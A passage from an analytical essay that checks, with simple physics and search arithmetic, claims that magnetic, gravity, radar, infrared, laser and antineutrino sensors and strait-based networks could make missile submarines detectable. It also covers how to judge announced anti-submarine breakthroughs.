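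Clark (2023) argues in *The US submarine force should be silent no more* that American submarines should make noise and hide in the confusion. Drones and decoys could fill an area with false contacts, and a classifier trained on old recordings might label many of them as submarines. This tactic suits attack submarines better than missile submarines that hide by dispersing. Noise in one part of the Atlantic would suggest where to start looking, unless decoys were also making noise in areas with no submarine.

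## Magnetic, gravity, radar, laser and neutrino detection

A submarine's steel hull, mass, wake and reactor all have physical effects that instruments can in principle measure without listening for sound, and quiet machinery and noisy decoys do not hide them. Navies have used magnetic detection since the Second World War. All these effects weaken with distance or depth, and the sea produces similar effects of its own.

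### The magnetism of a steel hull

Earth's magnetic field magnetises a steel submarine, which slightly distorts the field around it. A magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields, can detect this distortion. Far enough away, the hull acts like a bar magnet, whose field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance reduces it to an eighth. Making a magnetometer a thousand times more sensitive therefore extends its range only tenfold, and only if the instrument's own noise had limited that range.

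Coy's (2025) Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, estimates the magnetism of the Columbia class, the next American missile submarine. The table below applies the cube law to the rounded estimate and gives field strength in picoteslas, or trillionths of a tesla. Earth's field measures tens of millions of picoteslas.

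| Distance from the submarine | Strength of the distortion |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 200 picoteslas |
| 1.2 km | 116 |
| 2.7 km | 10 |
| 6 km | 0.9 |
| 10 km | 0.2 |
| 30 km | 0.007 |

The estimate does not have to be very accurate. If the hull were ten times more or less magnetic, the distance at which its field has a given strength would change by only about a factor of two.

CAE makes a magnetic detector for the US Navy's anti-submarine helicopters and gives its range as 1,200 metres. At that distance, a submarine's distortion of the magnetic field is more than 100 times stronger than the internal noise of such an instrument, which Coy puts at 0.3 to 1 picotesla for slow readings. The detector is therefore sensitive enough to work much further away, but its range is limited by everything else that changes the field, including the aircraft's own metal, magnetic rocks and moving seawater. In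 one experiment with an airborne magnetometer, random fluctuations of about 10 picoteslas remained after the researchers filtered the data. A crew that needed a signal ten times stronger than those fluctuations would detect a submarine at about 1.3 kilometres, close to the advertised range.

CAE's detector is a quantum magnetometer, because it measures the magnetic field from the quantum states of helium atoms. Newer types use defects in diamonds, ultracold atoms or superconducting circuits, and some are thousands of times more sensitive.

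### Six kilometres and more

Stefanick gives about one kilometre as the usual magnetic detection range and, citing the European Leadership Network (2020), mentions a claim that quantum magnetometers could detect missile submarines at six kilometres. At that distance, a submarine's magnetic distortion is about 0.9 picoteslas. The best laboratory instruments can easily measure that, but it is only about a tenth of the noise that remained in the airborne experiment.

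David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering at City St George's, University of London, suggests that the new magnetic instruments could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away. At 30 kilometres, however, the hull's magnetic distortion is more than 1,000 times weaker than the environmental noise. Superconducting sensors can measure such weak fields, but in the open air they also pick up every other magnetic disturbance. Coy treats ten kilometres as the upper limit for the near future, reachable only if engineers could remove the environmental noise entirely.

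Both claims therefore depend on better noise removal, which is possible. For example, several magnetometers some distance apart would all register a disturbance from the Sun, and a computer could subtract it. Noise that differs from place to place is harder to remove.

A detector that really worked at six kilometres would greatly improve searches by aircraft. A patrol aircraft flying at 370 kilometres an hour, 500 metres above the submarine, searches about 800 square kilometres an hour with a detection range of 1.2 kilometres and 4,400 with a range of six. By the random-search formula, ten such aircraft in the air at all times would need about five months at the shorter range, or four weeks at the longer, for a 95% chance of finding one boat in ten million square kilometres. They would still have to track it after finding it.

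Most quantum magnetometers measure only the total strength of the field. Where the submarine's field lies at right angles to Earth's, the total hardly changes, so an aircraft can cross part of the disturbed area without detecting it. Vector magnetometers also measure the field's direction. *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks* (2025) compares the two types and notes that magnetic networks are most useful in relatively shallow water, because a submarine's field weakens with the cube of distance. In ocean four kilometres deep, a magnetometer on the seabed would be more than three kilometres below a submarine directly overhead. The paper also notes that quantum magnetometers can be smaller and use less power than older ones of equal sensitivity, which makes them easier to put on drones or along a strait.

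Navies can also reduce the signal. They demagnetise submarines at special facilities, an effect that lasts some months, and they can fit electrical coils that cancel part of the field. The Soviet Union built some hulls of titanium, which is not magnetic. Stefanick points out that decoys become easier to make as magnetometers improve. A strong permanent magnet weighing about 35 grams produces a field at 100 metres as strong as a missile submarine's at six kilometres. A single sensor that measured only field strength could not distinguish the magnet from the submarine, but a group of sensors could.

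Forecasts about quantum sensors vary widely. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the first country to put quantum technologies into military service will eliminate the comparative advantage of submarines. In *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, Rand (2023) surveyed the sensitivity of prototypes, estimated their effect on submarine detection over ten years, and expected gradual improvements. Sanchez later reached a similar conclusion. The noise figures above support Rand and Sanchez, at least until someone demonstrates much better noise removal at sea.

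Submarines also produce weak electric fields because different metals in the hull react with seawater. Stefanick puts the detection range at tens of metres, which is useful for a naval mine but not for searching an ocean.

### Gravity and a hull that weighs the same as water

A submerged missile submarine hardly changes the gravitational pull on a distant instrument, even though it has a mass of around 20,000 tonnes. It floats at a constant depth because it weighs the same as the water it displaces, so its pull is almost the same as that water's would be.

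A small effect remains because the mass is not spread evenly. Heavy machinery and ballast sit low in the hull, which keeps the boat upright, with more air higher up. The remaining pull falls with the cube of distance. If the centre of mass is half a metre below the centre of the displaced water, an instrument that can register a billionth of Earth's gravity would detect the pull at about 50 metres. Uneven loading along the hull might raise that to 100 metres. Even if the submarine displaced no water, the same instrument would detect its full mass at only about 370 metres.

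BGR's *A New Quantum Breakthrough Could End Submarine Stealth For Good* suggests that quantum gravimeters could detect a submarine from the dip in gravity as it displaces water. These instruments cool rubidium atoms almost to absolute zero, use lasers to send each atom's quantum wave along two paths, and measure gravity from the pattern formed when the paths rejoin. They can measure tiny changes in gravity and are becoming portable. They are suited to finding underground tunnels, because a tunnel full of air has much less mass than the rock it replaces, but a submarine at constant depth has the same mass as the water it displaces.

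The sea also changes gravity readings more than a submarine does. If the water above a seabed gravimeter rises by just over two centimetres, the reading changes by about a billionth of Earth's gravity. On a ship or aircraft, the motion of the vehicle adds far more noise. Stefanick reports that gravity surveys from ships and aircraft resolve features one to ten kilometres across, and sees no clear advantage in gravity sensors over magnetic ones.

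Missile submarines may benefit from quantum sensors more than their hunters do. Rand lists navigation without outside signals as one of the main uses of gravimeters and quantum accelerometers. A submarine that always knew its position would have less reason to come near the surface for a satellite fix.

### Wakes in radar images

A moving submarine disturbs the water, and some of the disturbance can reach the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into one detailed image, can show small changes in the roughness of the sea. It works at night and through cloud, and satellites already use it to find ships.

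A moving submarine may be detectable by its Kelvin wake, the V-shaped pattern of waves behind it. At 5 knots the longest waves are about four metres long, and the effect at the surface weakens by a factor of about 500 for every wavelength of depth. A submarine 100 metres down is about 24 wavelengths deep, so it leaves no measurable Kelvin wake. At 20 knots the longest waves are 68 metres long, and the same depth weakens them by a factor of about 10,000. A fast submarine just below the surface is much easier to detect by its wake.

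According to 19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare*, China claims to have developed a drone-carried quantum magnetometer and a system that tracks the faint magnetic signature of Kelvin wakes. The article describes both as emerging tools that have not been proven to transform submarine warfare. The second system might work against fast, shallow submarines, but a missile submarine on patrol makes almost no Kelvin wake.

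Internal waves are harder to rule out. A submarine can create these waves, which travel along the boundaries between lighter and heavier water and can cause weak currents at the surface some distance behind it. The currents change the small ripples that reflect radar. But passing ships, tides and the seabed also cause internal waves, and wind roughens the surface enough to hide faint patterns. Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation in which the chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar was far away relative to its speed.

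The last condition is a disadvantage for satellites. A synthetic aperture radar shows moving water in the wrong place in its image. The error equals the water's speed towards the radar multiplied by the radar's distance from the water and divided by the radar's own speed. For a satellite 800 kilometres away moving at 7.5 kilometres a second, water moving towards it at half a metre a second appears more than 50 metres out of place. On a choppy sea, these errors smear the image.

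The United States and the Soviet Union both studied wake detection intensively from the 1970s. Stefanick finds no public evidence that satellite radar can detect deep, slow missile submarines with a high success rate and few false alarms. But radar on drones or aircraft may help defend a bastion, because attack submarines hunting there may have to move fast in shallow water.

### Thermal wakes in infrared images

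The top layer of the sea, less than a millimetre thick, is usually slightly cooler than the water below because it loses heat to the air. A vehicle moving underneath pushes warmer water up into this cool skin, which can leave a trail in an infrared image. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large-scale set of real images of such trails.

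From 2023 to 2025, researchers filmed small underwater drones in Chinese lakes, at the port of Tianjin and in sheltered seas near Zhuhai and Shenzhen. Their camera could register temperature differences of 0.02 degrees. The 161,485 images show that the drones left thermal trails, which reached about 42 times the length of the vehicle and lasted for several minutes.

Wind makes swirls that look like a drone's trail up close. In one sequence, the temperature at one point in the trail was closer to that of two wind swirls than to that of another point in the trail. Only the trail's overall shape, which followed the drone's path, distinguished it from the swirls. But when gusts lined up with the drone's course, they made false trails so convincing that several experts had to compare their judgements, even though they had a record of where the drone had been.

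Zhang and colleagues trained more than 30 published image detectors on some days' recordings and tested them on others. The best reached an average precision of 4.7 out of 100, most scored below 2, and several could not learn the task. Most of the detectors were designed for other kinds of target, such as small, compact hot objects. A detector that looked for long trails following a plausible course might do much better.

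In a physical model, the greatest detectable depth for these drones and this camera was 4.5 times the vehicle's diameter. At the same ratio, a missile submarine with a hull 13 metres wide would be detectable down to about 59 metres, but British ones patrol hundreds of metres down. The ratio may not hold for a hull that size, since wakes also depend on speed and on the layers in the water. The researchers ran the trials in winds up to a strong breeze, but in lakes and sheltered water without ocean swell.

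The trials deliberately excluded warm cooling water, which a nuclear submarine releases and which could make it easier to detect. If a boat at 5 knots puts 30 megawatts of heat into a stream of water as wide as its hull, the stream warms by only about 0.02 degrees. If the sea gets one degree warmer for every 50 metres towards the surface, the stream stops rising after about a metre, where the surrounding water is equally warm. In winter or polar seas, where the temperature may change little with depth, the stream could rise further, but it would mix with colder water on the way.

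### Lasers from aircraft and space

Seawater absorbs and scatters a lidar's laser light on the way down and back up. If the light loses 2% of its strength per metre, which is about as clear as the ocean gets, one part in 57 survives a return trip to 100 metres, one part in 3,200 to 200 metres, and about one part in 590 million to 500 metres. These figures don't include the further loss from light that the target fails to reflect.

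CSIS puts the current depth limit for laser detection at 200 metres and notes that some people expect it to reach 500. At the rate above, light returning from 500 metres is about 180,000 times weaker than light returning from 200 metres. No sensible increase in laser power would make up for that, and a submarine could escape a system limited to 200 metres by going deeper.

A satellite must also hit the submarine with enough pulses, which Stefanick assumes means at least three on a hull about ten metres wide. Since the satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second, it has to fire some 2,000 pulses every second. In one published model, a usable return from the ocean takes one joule per pulse, so the laser has to emit about two kilowatts. Laser weapons start at around ten kilowatts. Pulses of five joules would approach the limit for eye safety.

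That laser scans only one line. A 170-metre hull may lie across the line or along it, so one beam effectively searches a strip about 116 metres wide, or 2,900 square kilometres an hour. Searching ten million square kilometres every six hours would take about 570 beams over the area at all times. Each satellite would spend only about 2% of its time there, so the system would need nearly 30,000 beams in orbit.

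Cloud would interrupt laser detection from satellites. According to figures that Stefanick cites, cloud covers the Taiwan Strait between 50% and nearly 80% of the time. At 65% cover, and if cloud on one pass were independent of cloud on the next, a satellite would get two clear views in a row only 12% of the time.

Much of the concern about space lasers comes from Guanlan, a Chinese mission to study the upper ocean by satellite. Its scientists described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean" down to about the thermocline, the layer where water cools quickly with depth. The mission is meant to measure properties such as water clarity and chlorophyll. Widely spaced samples and infrequent satellite passes are enough for that, but a search for submarines needs dense coverage repeated every few hours.

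In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese military strategy also called "Transparent Ocean", with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. Such a network could threaten submarines near China even if no laser can reach patrol depth.

### Antineutrinos from the reactor

A nuclear reactor constantly produces antineutrinos, particles that pass through water, rock and steel almost without interacting. A submarine cannot block them and can reduce them only by running its reactor at lower power. Nearly all of them also pass through a detector, so it has to be enormous to catch even a few. The number reaching the detector falls with the square of its distance from the reactor.

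In a 1988 report, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, analysed antineutrino detection in the open ocean. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calls the report's conclusion "rather negative" but considers its basic method sound. Hallsjö examines whether better detectors could work in a strait.

Its main example is a detector filled with 20,000 tonnes of liquid, about the mass of a missile submarine, in the Strait of Gibraltar. A 100-megawatt submarine passes about three kilometres away at 18 knots. Over six hours, the detector would record an average of 1.6 antineutrinos from the submarine and 0.1 background events. If operators raise the alarm at two events, they detect the submarine 51% of the time and get a false alarm in 0.55% of six-hour periods when no submarine passes. Half the submarine's antineutrinos arrive in the roughly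 11 minutes centred on its closest approach, but by the end of the six hours the submarine is 100 kilometres past the detector.

These results assume a channel six kilometres wide. The real strait is more than twice as wide at its narrowest point, so a submarine might be able to pass further from the detector. The detector needs about 300 metres of water above it to block cosmic rays. It could not tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine with a similar reactor.

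Slowing down may help the submarine, but it is unclear how much. Hallsjö assumes that reactor power rises with the cube of speed, which would give a boat passing at 5 knots only about a 2% chance of setting off the alarm. But the reactor also supplies electricity for the crew and equipment. If it ran at 15 megawatts even at low speed, the chance would be about 35%, because a slow boat spends longer near the detector.

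Distance is a much bigger problem. The same detector, placed 100 kilometres from the 18-knot submarine, would record about one antineutrino from the submarine every eight days. Hallsjö estimates that matching the Gibraltar result across the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take 133 detectors, containing nearly 2.7 million tonnes of liquid in total. The method is physically possible in a few deep, narrow passages, but JASON's negative conclusion still holds for the open ocean.

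### Using the methods together

A method too unreliable to use alone might still narrow the search for another. Stupples expects satellites to flag anomalies for local sensors to investigate. Suppose a radar satellite images a strip 100 kilometres wide and produces one false wake per 10,000 square kilometres. Each hour of imaging would produce 250 false contacts. An aircraft with a 1.2-kilometre magnetic detector, arriving an hour after a contact, would have to search 270 square kilometres, which would take 20 minutes. Checking every contact would keep more than 80 aircraft searching at any moment, not counting those flying out or back.

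If radar reported only one false wake per million square kilometres, a single aircraft could check the radar's detections. Radar and aircraft together could therefore be powerful if the radar rarely raised false alarms and still detected deep, slow submarines. Nobody has published results that show both.

The table compares methods of detecting a missile submarine on patrol. It assumes aircraft fly at 370 kilometres an hour and a thermal camera covers a strip one kilometre wide. Each fixed instrument covers one small area continuously. For comparison, an attack submarine searches 200 square kilometres an hour with the 10-kilometre sonar range used earlier.

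| Method | Range | Area covered per hour | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic detector on an aircraft | About 1.2 km | 800 sq km | Cube law and background noise |
| Quantum magnetic detector, as claimed | 6 km | 4,400 sq km | Noise about ten times stronger than the signal |
| Electric field sensor | Tens of metres | Fixed, about 0.01 sq km | Natural electrical noise |
| Gravimeter | 50 to 100 m (estimate) | Fixed, up to 0.03 sq km | Submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces |
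| Satellite radar | No demonstrated range against deep, slow boats | 2.5 million sq km | Faint wakes, wind and false alarms |
| Thermal camera on an aircraft | Perhaps 60 m of depth | 370 sq km | Depth and similar patterns made by wind |
| Laser on a satellite | At most 200 m of depth | 2,900 sq km per beam | Loss of light in water, and cloud |
| Antineutrino detector | About 3 km | Fixed, about 30 sq km | 20,000 tonnes of liquid for each detector |

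## Straits and shallow seas compared with the open ocean

Most of the sensors described so far can detect a quiet missile submarine from a few kilometres away at best. That range is far too short for searching an ocean, but it may be enough for watching a strait. So many people who doubt that the whole ocean will become transparent still expect submarines to become easier to detect at chokepoints and near coasts.

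Seif (2026), in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, takes this view of China's sensors. Seif, who commands the US Navy's submarine forces, was testifying to a commission that advises Congress on China. Seif predicts a narrower "stealth margin" near chokepoints and in other waters that matter in a crisis, but not "transparency". Because Seif is asking for money and also commands submarines, there are reasons both to overstate the threat and to understate submarines' weaknesses, so the forecast is worth checking with some arithmetic.

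### A line across the Miyako Strait

The Miyako Strait, between the Japanese islands of Okinawa and Miyako, is the main route from the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea into the open Pacific. It is about 250 kilometres wide. A navy can watch it with just a line of sensors from one side to the other, because any submarine passing through has to cross that line. Each sensor covers a stretch twice as long as its detection range, so the number needed is 250 kilometres divided by twice the range.

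Stefanick reports Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away two American systems could detect Chinese submarines near the strait. One is a long SOSUS array on the seabed, and the other is the SQR-19, a shorter array that a ship tows at low speed. Each can listen for machinery tones in narrow frequency bands or measure total noise across a broad band. The table also gives the number of arrays needed to close the strait.

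| Array and method | Range, slow submarine | Arrays needed | Range, fast submarine | Arrays needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed, narrow bands | 30–63 km | 2 to 5 | 52–90 km | 2 to 3 |
| Seabed, broad band | 5–52 km | 3 to 25 | 50–89 km | 2 to 3 |
| Towed, narrow bands | 1–6 km | 21 to 125 | 4–49 km | 3 to 32 |
| Towed, broad band | 1–3 km | 42 to 125 | 3–46 km | 3 to 42 |

A missile submarine would go through the strait slowly. Two to five seabed arrays could close the strait to it if they can pick out its tones. Closing the strait with towed arrays would take at least 21 ships spread along the line. A ship patrolling back and forth at 10 knots covers more than a stationary one, but it would still intercept only about 11% of submarines crossing at 5 knots with a detection range of 6 kilometres, and about 2% with a range of 1 kilometre.

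A slow crossing also gives the seabed arrays more time to detect a submarine. If five arrays lie 50 kilometres apart and each has a range of 30 kilometres, a submarine that passes midway between two of them stays within range for more than three hours.

The estimates come from a model and apply to Chinese boats. By the open-source noise levels cited earlier, American boats are 15 to 25 decibels quieter. For a boat 20 decibels quieter, the detection ranges would shrink at least tenfold, to at most 3 to 6 kilometres, and closing the strait to it would take at least 20 to 42 seabed arrays, a number a major power could still afford.

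The open ocean is much harder to cover than a strait. Thirteen sensors with a range of 10 kilometres can span the Miyako Strait, but covering ten million square kilometres of open ocean takes 38,500. Halving the range doubles the number of sensors needed for a line but quadruples the number needed for an area. As submarines get quieter and the range shrinks, the ocean network therefore becomes unaffordable long before the line stops being practical. False alarms are also easier to handle in a strait. If each sensor tests its data once a minute and gives a false alarm in one test out of 10,000, the line produces about two a day and the ocean network 230 an hour. In a busy strait, though, passing ships would cause far more confusion than random noise.

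### What shallow water changes

The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, and the Bohai, at its northern end, is shallower, so a missile submarine there cannot hide by diving hundreds of metres. A magnetometer on the seabed would be close enough to detect a steel hull passing overhead. A cable from shore can power the magnetometer and carry back its data, and aircraft from nearby bases can investigate a contact quickly.

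Covering a whole shallow sea is still a much bigger job than closing a strait. The Yellow Sea covers about 380,000 square kilometres. Stefanick cites active-sonar ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres there, and at those ranges full coverage would take roughly 6,000 to 12,000 sonars.

Sound is also harder to use in shallow water, because it keeps striking the surface and the seabed and loses strength each time. The loss depends on the seabed's slope and on whether it is mud, sand or rock. Stefanick cites measurements from the edge of the continental shelf east of Hainan, where a small change in direction altered the loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Under spherical spreading, that is a factor of 10 to 32 in range, so an array that detects a submarine 30 kilometres away in one direction might detect it only 1 to 3 kilometres away in a slightly different one. A line of sensors that looks continuous on a map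 could therefore have gaps.

Background noise also varies. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, it can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, it has recently risen by about 10 decibels per decade as shipping has increased. Another 20 years at that rate would make the noise 100 times stronger, and that alone would cut a passive sonar's range to a tenth or less. Stefanick judges that differences in local conditions can shorten passive detection ranges more than decades of submarine quieting have.

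Wrecks and rocks return echoes to an active sonar, and a steel wreck also disturbs a magnetometer. But wrecks don't move, so the operators of a permanent network can map them once and then ignore them. They can also measure the temperature, salinity and currents year after year and learn where sound travels well. A foreign submarine that visits for a few weeks has poorer charts. Shallow water therefore usually causes more difficulty for the visitor than for the local navy.

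### The networks off China, Russia and Britain

China is building its networks mainly to find American and allied submarines that approach its coast. Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, described one of them, the Blue Ocean Information Network, to the same commission. It combines fixed and floating platforms, buoys with satellite links, underwater drones and sonar arrays to watch submarines in waters such as the South China Sea. It also collects measurements of the water that make sonar work better.

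The Transparent Ocean programme is more ambitious. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, lists its five layers:

- observatories and listening arrays on the seabed, joined by cables
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile-phone network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- satellites that observe the ocean
- AI that combines all the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain"

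Horowitz judges that the programme is still at the research and prototype stage, and that AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because underwater communication is so difficult.

China had built parts of a network before these plans. Stefanick cites a fibre-optic listening array, connected to the shore, that was completed in 2010. In 2017, Chinese state media announced spending of more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. At the $100,000 per sensor assumed earlier, that would pay for 3,000 sensors. These could monitor many straits, but covering the South China Sea alone would take about 13,500 sensors, each with a detection range of 10 kilometres.

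Seif acknowledges that open sources cannot verify how well any particular Chinese system works. Studeman (2026), a former head of US naval intelligence, believes China has not yet matched American technical knowledge or experience under water.

Russia's Harmony network has the narrower purpose of detecting foreign submarines that approach the nuclear forces in the Barents Sea. *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, traces how Russia obtained the equipment. Over about a decade, a company in Cyprus with hidden links to a Russian defence contractor bought more than $50 million worth of sonars, underwater robots, fibre-optic cable and ships.

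Naval News' *Russia's Harmony Network* places the sensors in an arc from Murmansk past Novaya Zemlya to Franz Josef Land, a position reporters inferred from the movements of survey ships. To guard the entrance to the Barents Sea, Russia would need a line between the North Cape and Svalbard, which both belong to Norway. Harmony can therefore detect an intruder only once it is inside. Russian commanders can then send aircraft and ships after it or move their missile submarines out of the way. Moving the submarines doesn't require the intruder's exact position, so even a fairly crude network could protect them. Naval News doubts that Russia can keep Harmony working for long, because sanctions make it hard to buy spare parts.

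Britain announced a network called Atlantic Net on 10 November 2026. It will use drones, sensors and AI to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic and give British warships and attack submarines earlier warning, according to the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026). The ministry also wants it to protect undersea cables and Britain's own missile submarines. The defence minister Luke Pollard expects it to start work in 2027 (Schuler, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*, 2026), and the head of the Royal Navy has promised it "within months" (Allison, *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*, 2026).

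At $100,000 per sensor, £90 million would buy roughly 1,000 sensors, with nothing left for drones, ships or staff. A line from Greenland through Iceland to Scotland would cross about 1,100 kilometres of water and need only about 55 sensors, if each could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away. The budget is reasonable for a few lines and some patrol areas, but far too small to cover the North Atlantic.

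### What a detection is worth once the boat is through

A sensor in a strait can only detect a submarine, and something else then has to locate it precisely and attack it. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) describes a hypothetical example of how this might work on a known submarine route. Seabed sensors detect a submarine and report it in short bursts of sound disguised as background noise. A large drone towing an array also detects the submarine. To avoid giving itself away by transmitting, the drone releases a smaller one, which surfaces and radios a patrol aircraft. The aircraft combines the two reports, drops sonar buoys to find the submarine's exact position, and prepares its torpedoes.

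Strachan's scenario is fictional, though many of its parts exist. In a US Navy exercise in 2026, a company used passive sensors to detect underwater drones and an active sonar buoy to locate them. This tested the handover between sensors, and it shows little about how far away such sensors could detect a missile submarine.

The aircraft has to arrive quickly. Suppose the sensors fix a boat's exact position as it leaves the Miyako Strait for the Pacific at 5 knots. The boat could then be anywhere in a growing half-circle. Aircraft search continuously, one at a time, using the magnetic detector described earlier, which covers 800 square kilometres an hour. The table gives the highest possible chance of finding the boat, however long the search continues.

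| Delay before the search starts | Highest chance of finding the boat |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | More than 99% |
| 6 hours | 63% |
| 1 day | 22% |
| 3 days | 8% |

A less precise first position lowers these chances. If the seabed array shows only that the boat is within 30 kilometres and its heading is unknown, an aircraft that starts an hour later has at most a 50% chance of finding it. Long detection range lets a few arrays cover a strait, but it also leaves the aircraft with more water to search. Crossing the bearings from two arrays that both detect the boat can narrow the search area, but that requires more arrays than the minimum in the first table.

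A contact that stays useful for six hours covers about 0.3% of a 77-day patrol. The watcher still learns that a boat is out, and perhaps which one. That helps with counting the boats at sea and can prompt an attack submarine waiting further out to start trailing it.

### Which boats are exposed first

How narrow a passage is matters less than who controls its shores.

| Country | Way to its patrol waters | Who controls the shores |
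|---|---|---|
| United States | From Washington State, the Strait of Juan de Fuca, about 20 km wide at its narrowest; from Georgia, straight into the Atlantic | United States and Canada |
| Britain | The Firth of Clyde and the North Channel, about 20 km wide at its narrowest | Britain |
| France | The entrance to the Brest roadstead, less than 2 km wide, then a broad, shallow shelf | France |
| Russia | Directly into the Barents Sea, or from Kamchatka through the Kuril Islands to the Sea of Okhotsk | Russia |
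| Russia, if its boats enter the Atlantic | Past northern Norway | Norway and other NATO members |
| China | Directly into the South China Sea or the Yellow Sea | China and its neighbours |
| China, if its boats enter the Pacific | The Miyako Strait, or the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines | Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines |

British and French boats have some of the narrowest exits. A single sensor with a range of 10 kilometres could span the North Channel. But a rival would have to plant it secretly, keep it powered and get its data out, in waters patrolled by the submarine's own navy. That navy can also use the narrow passage to check whether anyone is following its boat.

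Foreign surveillance in coastal waters is still a real risk. Fox and Lion's *UK invests £90m in Atlantic Net undersea defence* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Britain accused Russian submarines of spending more than a month in and around its waters, which Russia denied. Studeman warns that Chinese merchant ships could drop sensors near American ports, and recommends recording the normal sounds around important bases so that unusual ones can be recognized. An undiscovered sensor would matter more to Britain or France than to the United States, because a submarine it detects leaving port may be the country's only one on patrol.

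Chinese boats are the most exposed if they leave their home waters, because they are noisier and the United States and Japan already have sensors at the exits. According to Brookes, Chinese military academics worry that American surveillance is likely to detect submarines even earlier, as they leave port. Russian boats that head for the Atlantic have a similar problem, because Norway runs modern sensor networks in the Norwegian Sea.

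But neither country has to send its boats through these passages. China's current missile can already reach part of the United States from home waters, and Brookes expects its planned successor, which will be carried on a submarine due in the late 2020s or 2030s, to reach much more. Longer-range missiles will make a detection line across the Miyako Strait less useful, however well it works, because Chinese submarines will have less need to cross it.

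A strait that is transparent in peacetime may also stop being so in a war. A fixed sensor network is hard to move, and the other side can jam it or cut its cables. In 2021, someone or something cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network, and Stefanick notes that Russia has developed special equipment for disrupting such systems. Stefanick also suggests that China or Russia might keep its missile submarines at home until it has attacked the sensors, then send a few out.

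The first submarines to become easy to detect may therefore be the attack submarines that enter Chinese or Russian waters to hunt missile submarines. They would have to operate among the defender's sensors, in shallow water and far from help. In that case, local transparency would at first make Chinese and Russian missile submarines safer.

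## How to judge announced and secret breakthroughs

Outsiders cannot test a navy's sensors, so they have to rely on announcements and on guesses about what navies keep secret. The announcements mostly come from people with a reason to publicise good results, but a few questions are enough to judge most of these claims. Silence is harder to interpret, because a navy would probably say nothing whether or not it could find missile submarines.

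### Questions to ask about an announcement

1. Did the test take place in a simulation, in a tank or lake, or in the open sea?
2. How large, fast, deep and noisy was the target?
3. What did the searchers know about its position at the start?
4. What were the detection range, the false-alarm rate and the area searched per hour?
5. Did the target use countermeasures, such as turning away or releasing decoys?
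6. How well did older methods do in the same test?
7. Who announced the result, and what did they stand to gain?

A simulation is useful for comparing search plans, but it contains only the difficulties its designers put in. Exercises at sea are better evidence. During RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, Lockheed Martin and the US Navy demonstrated an AI sonar system in the summer of 2026 that engineers can retrain quickly, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026). But the submarine in an exercise usually belongs to a friendly navy and stays in an agreed area.

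Detection range depends as much on the target as on the setting. *A new off-grid fiber-optic system spots underwater targets 100km out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a Dutch company's listening system, but another headline for the same article describes the target as an oil tanker. If a tanker is 50 decibels louder than a quiet missile submarine, which is a plausible assumption, the sound-spreading model used earlier implies that a sensor barely able to detect the tanker at 100 kilometres would detect the submarine only within about 40 metres.

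A stationary target is also much easier to find. Electronics360's *Drones vs. submarine* (2025) describes a simulated drone swarm hunting a submarine that neither moved nor evaded. In the search formulas above, reaching a 95% chance of finding a submarine takes about three times as long if it is moving.

A detection rate means nothing without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that sounds the alarm constantly will find 100% of submarines.

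### The study that gave submarines a 5% chance

In August 2025, the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* published a study, led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, of an AI system for hunting submarines. *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, an article by Chen in the South China Morning Post, made the study widely known. The system combines data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the water's temperature and salinity. It then selects where to search next instead of following a fixed pattern.

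The test was a computer simulation, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). Heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* says the system located and tracked the submarine in about 95% of cases. The simulated submarines zigzagged, moved to a resting position and used decoys, so the study accounts for countermeasures better than many others do. But Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* says the researchers trained the algorithms to identify such tactics. A real crew might try something that was not in the training data.

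The 5% chance of survival seems to be 100% minus the 95% chance of being located. That is right only if the attackers sink every submarine they locate. If their weapons succeeded 70% of the time, about a third of the submarines would survive.

Neither DW nor heise gives the size of the search area, the number of sensors, the submarine's noise level or the false-alarm rate. The area alone could change the result completely. Under the random-search formula, a force with a 95% chance of finding a submarine in 10,000 square kilometres has a 0.3% chance in 10 million square kilometres with the same effort.

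Other Chinese simulations show how strongly the scenario affects the percentage. *On-call antisubmarine path planning for AUVs* models underwater drones sent to an area where someone has already reported a submarine. Two drones had an 81% chance of detecting it, and three had 93%. If each drone's chance of detecting the submarine is independent of the others', a fourth would raise the total to about 96% without any improvement in the AI. With three drones, the new algorithm raised the chance of detection by only 0.6% over the older one.

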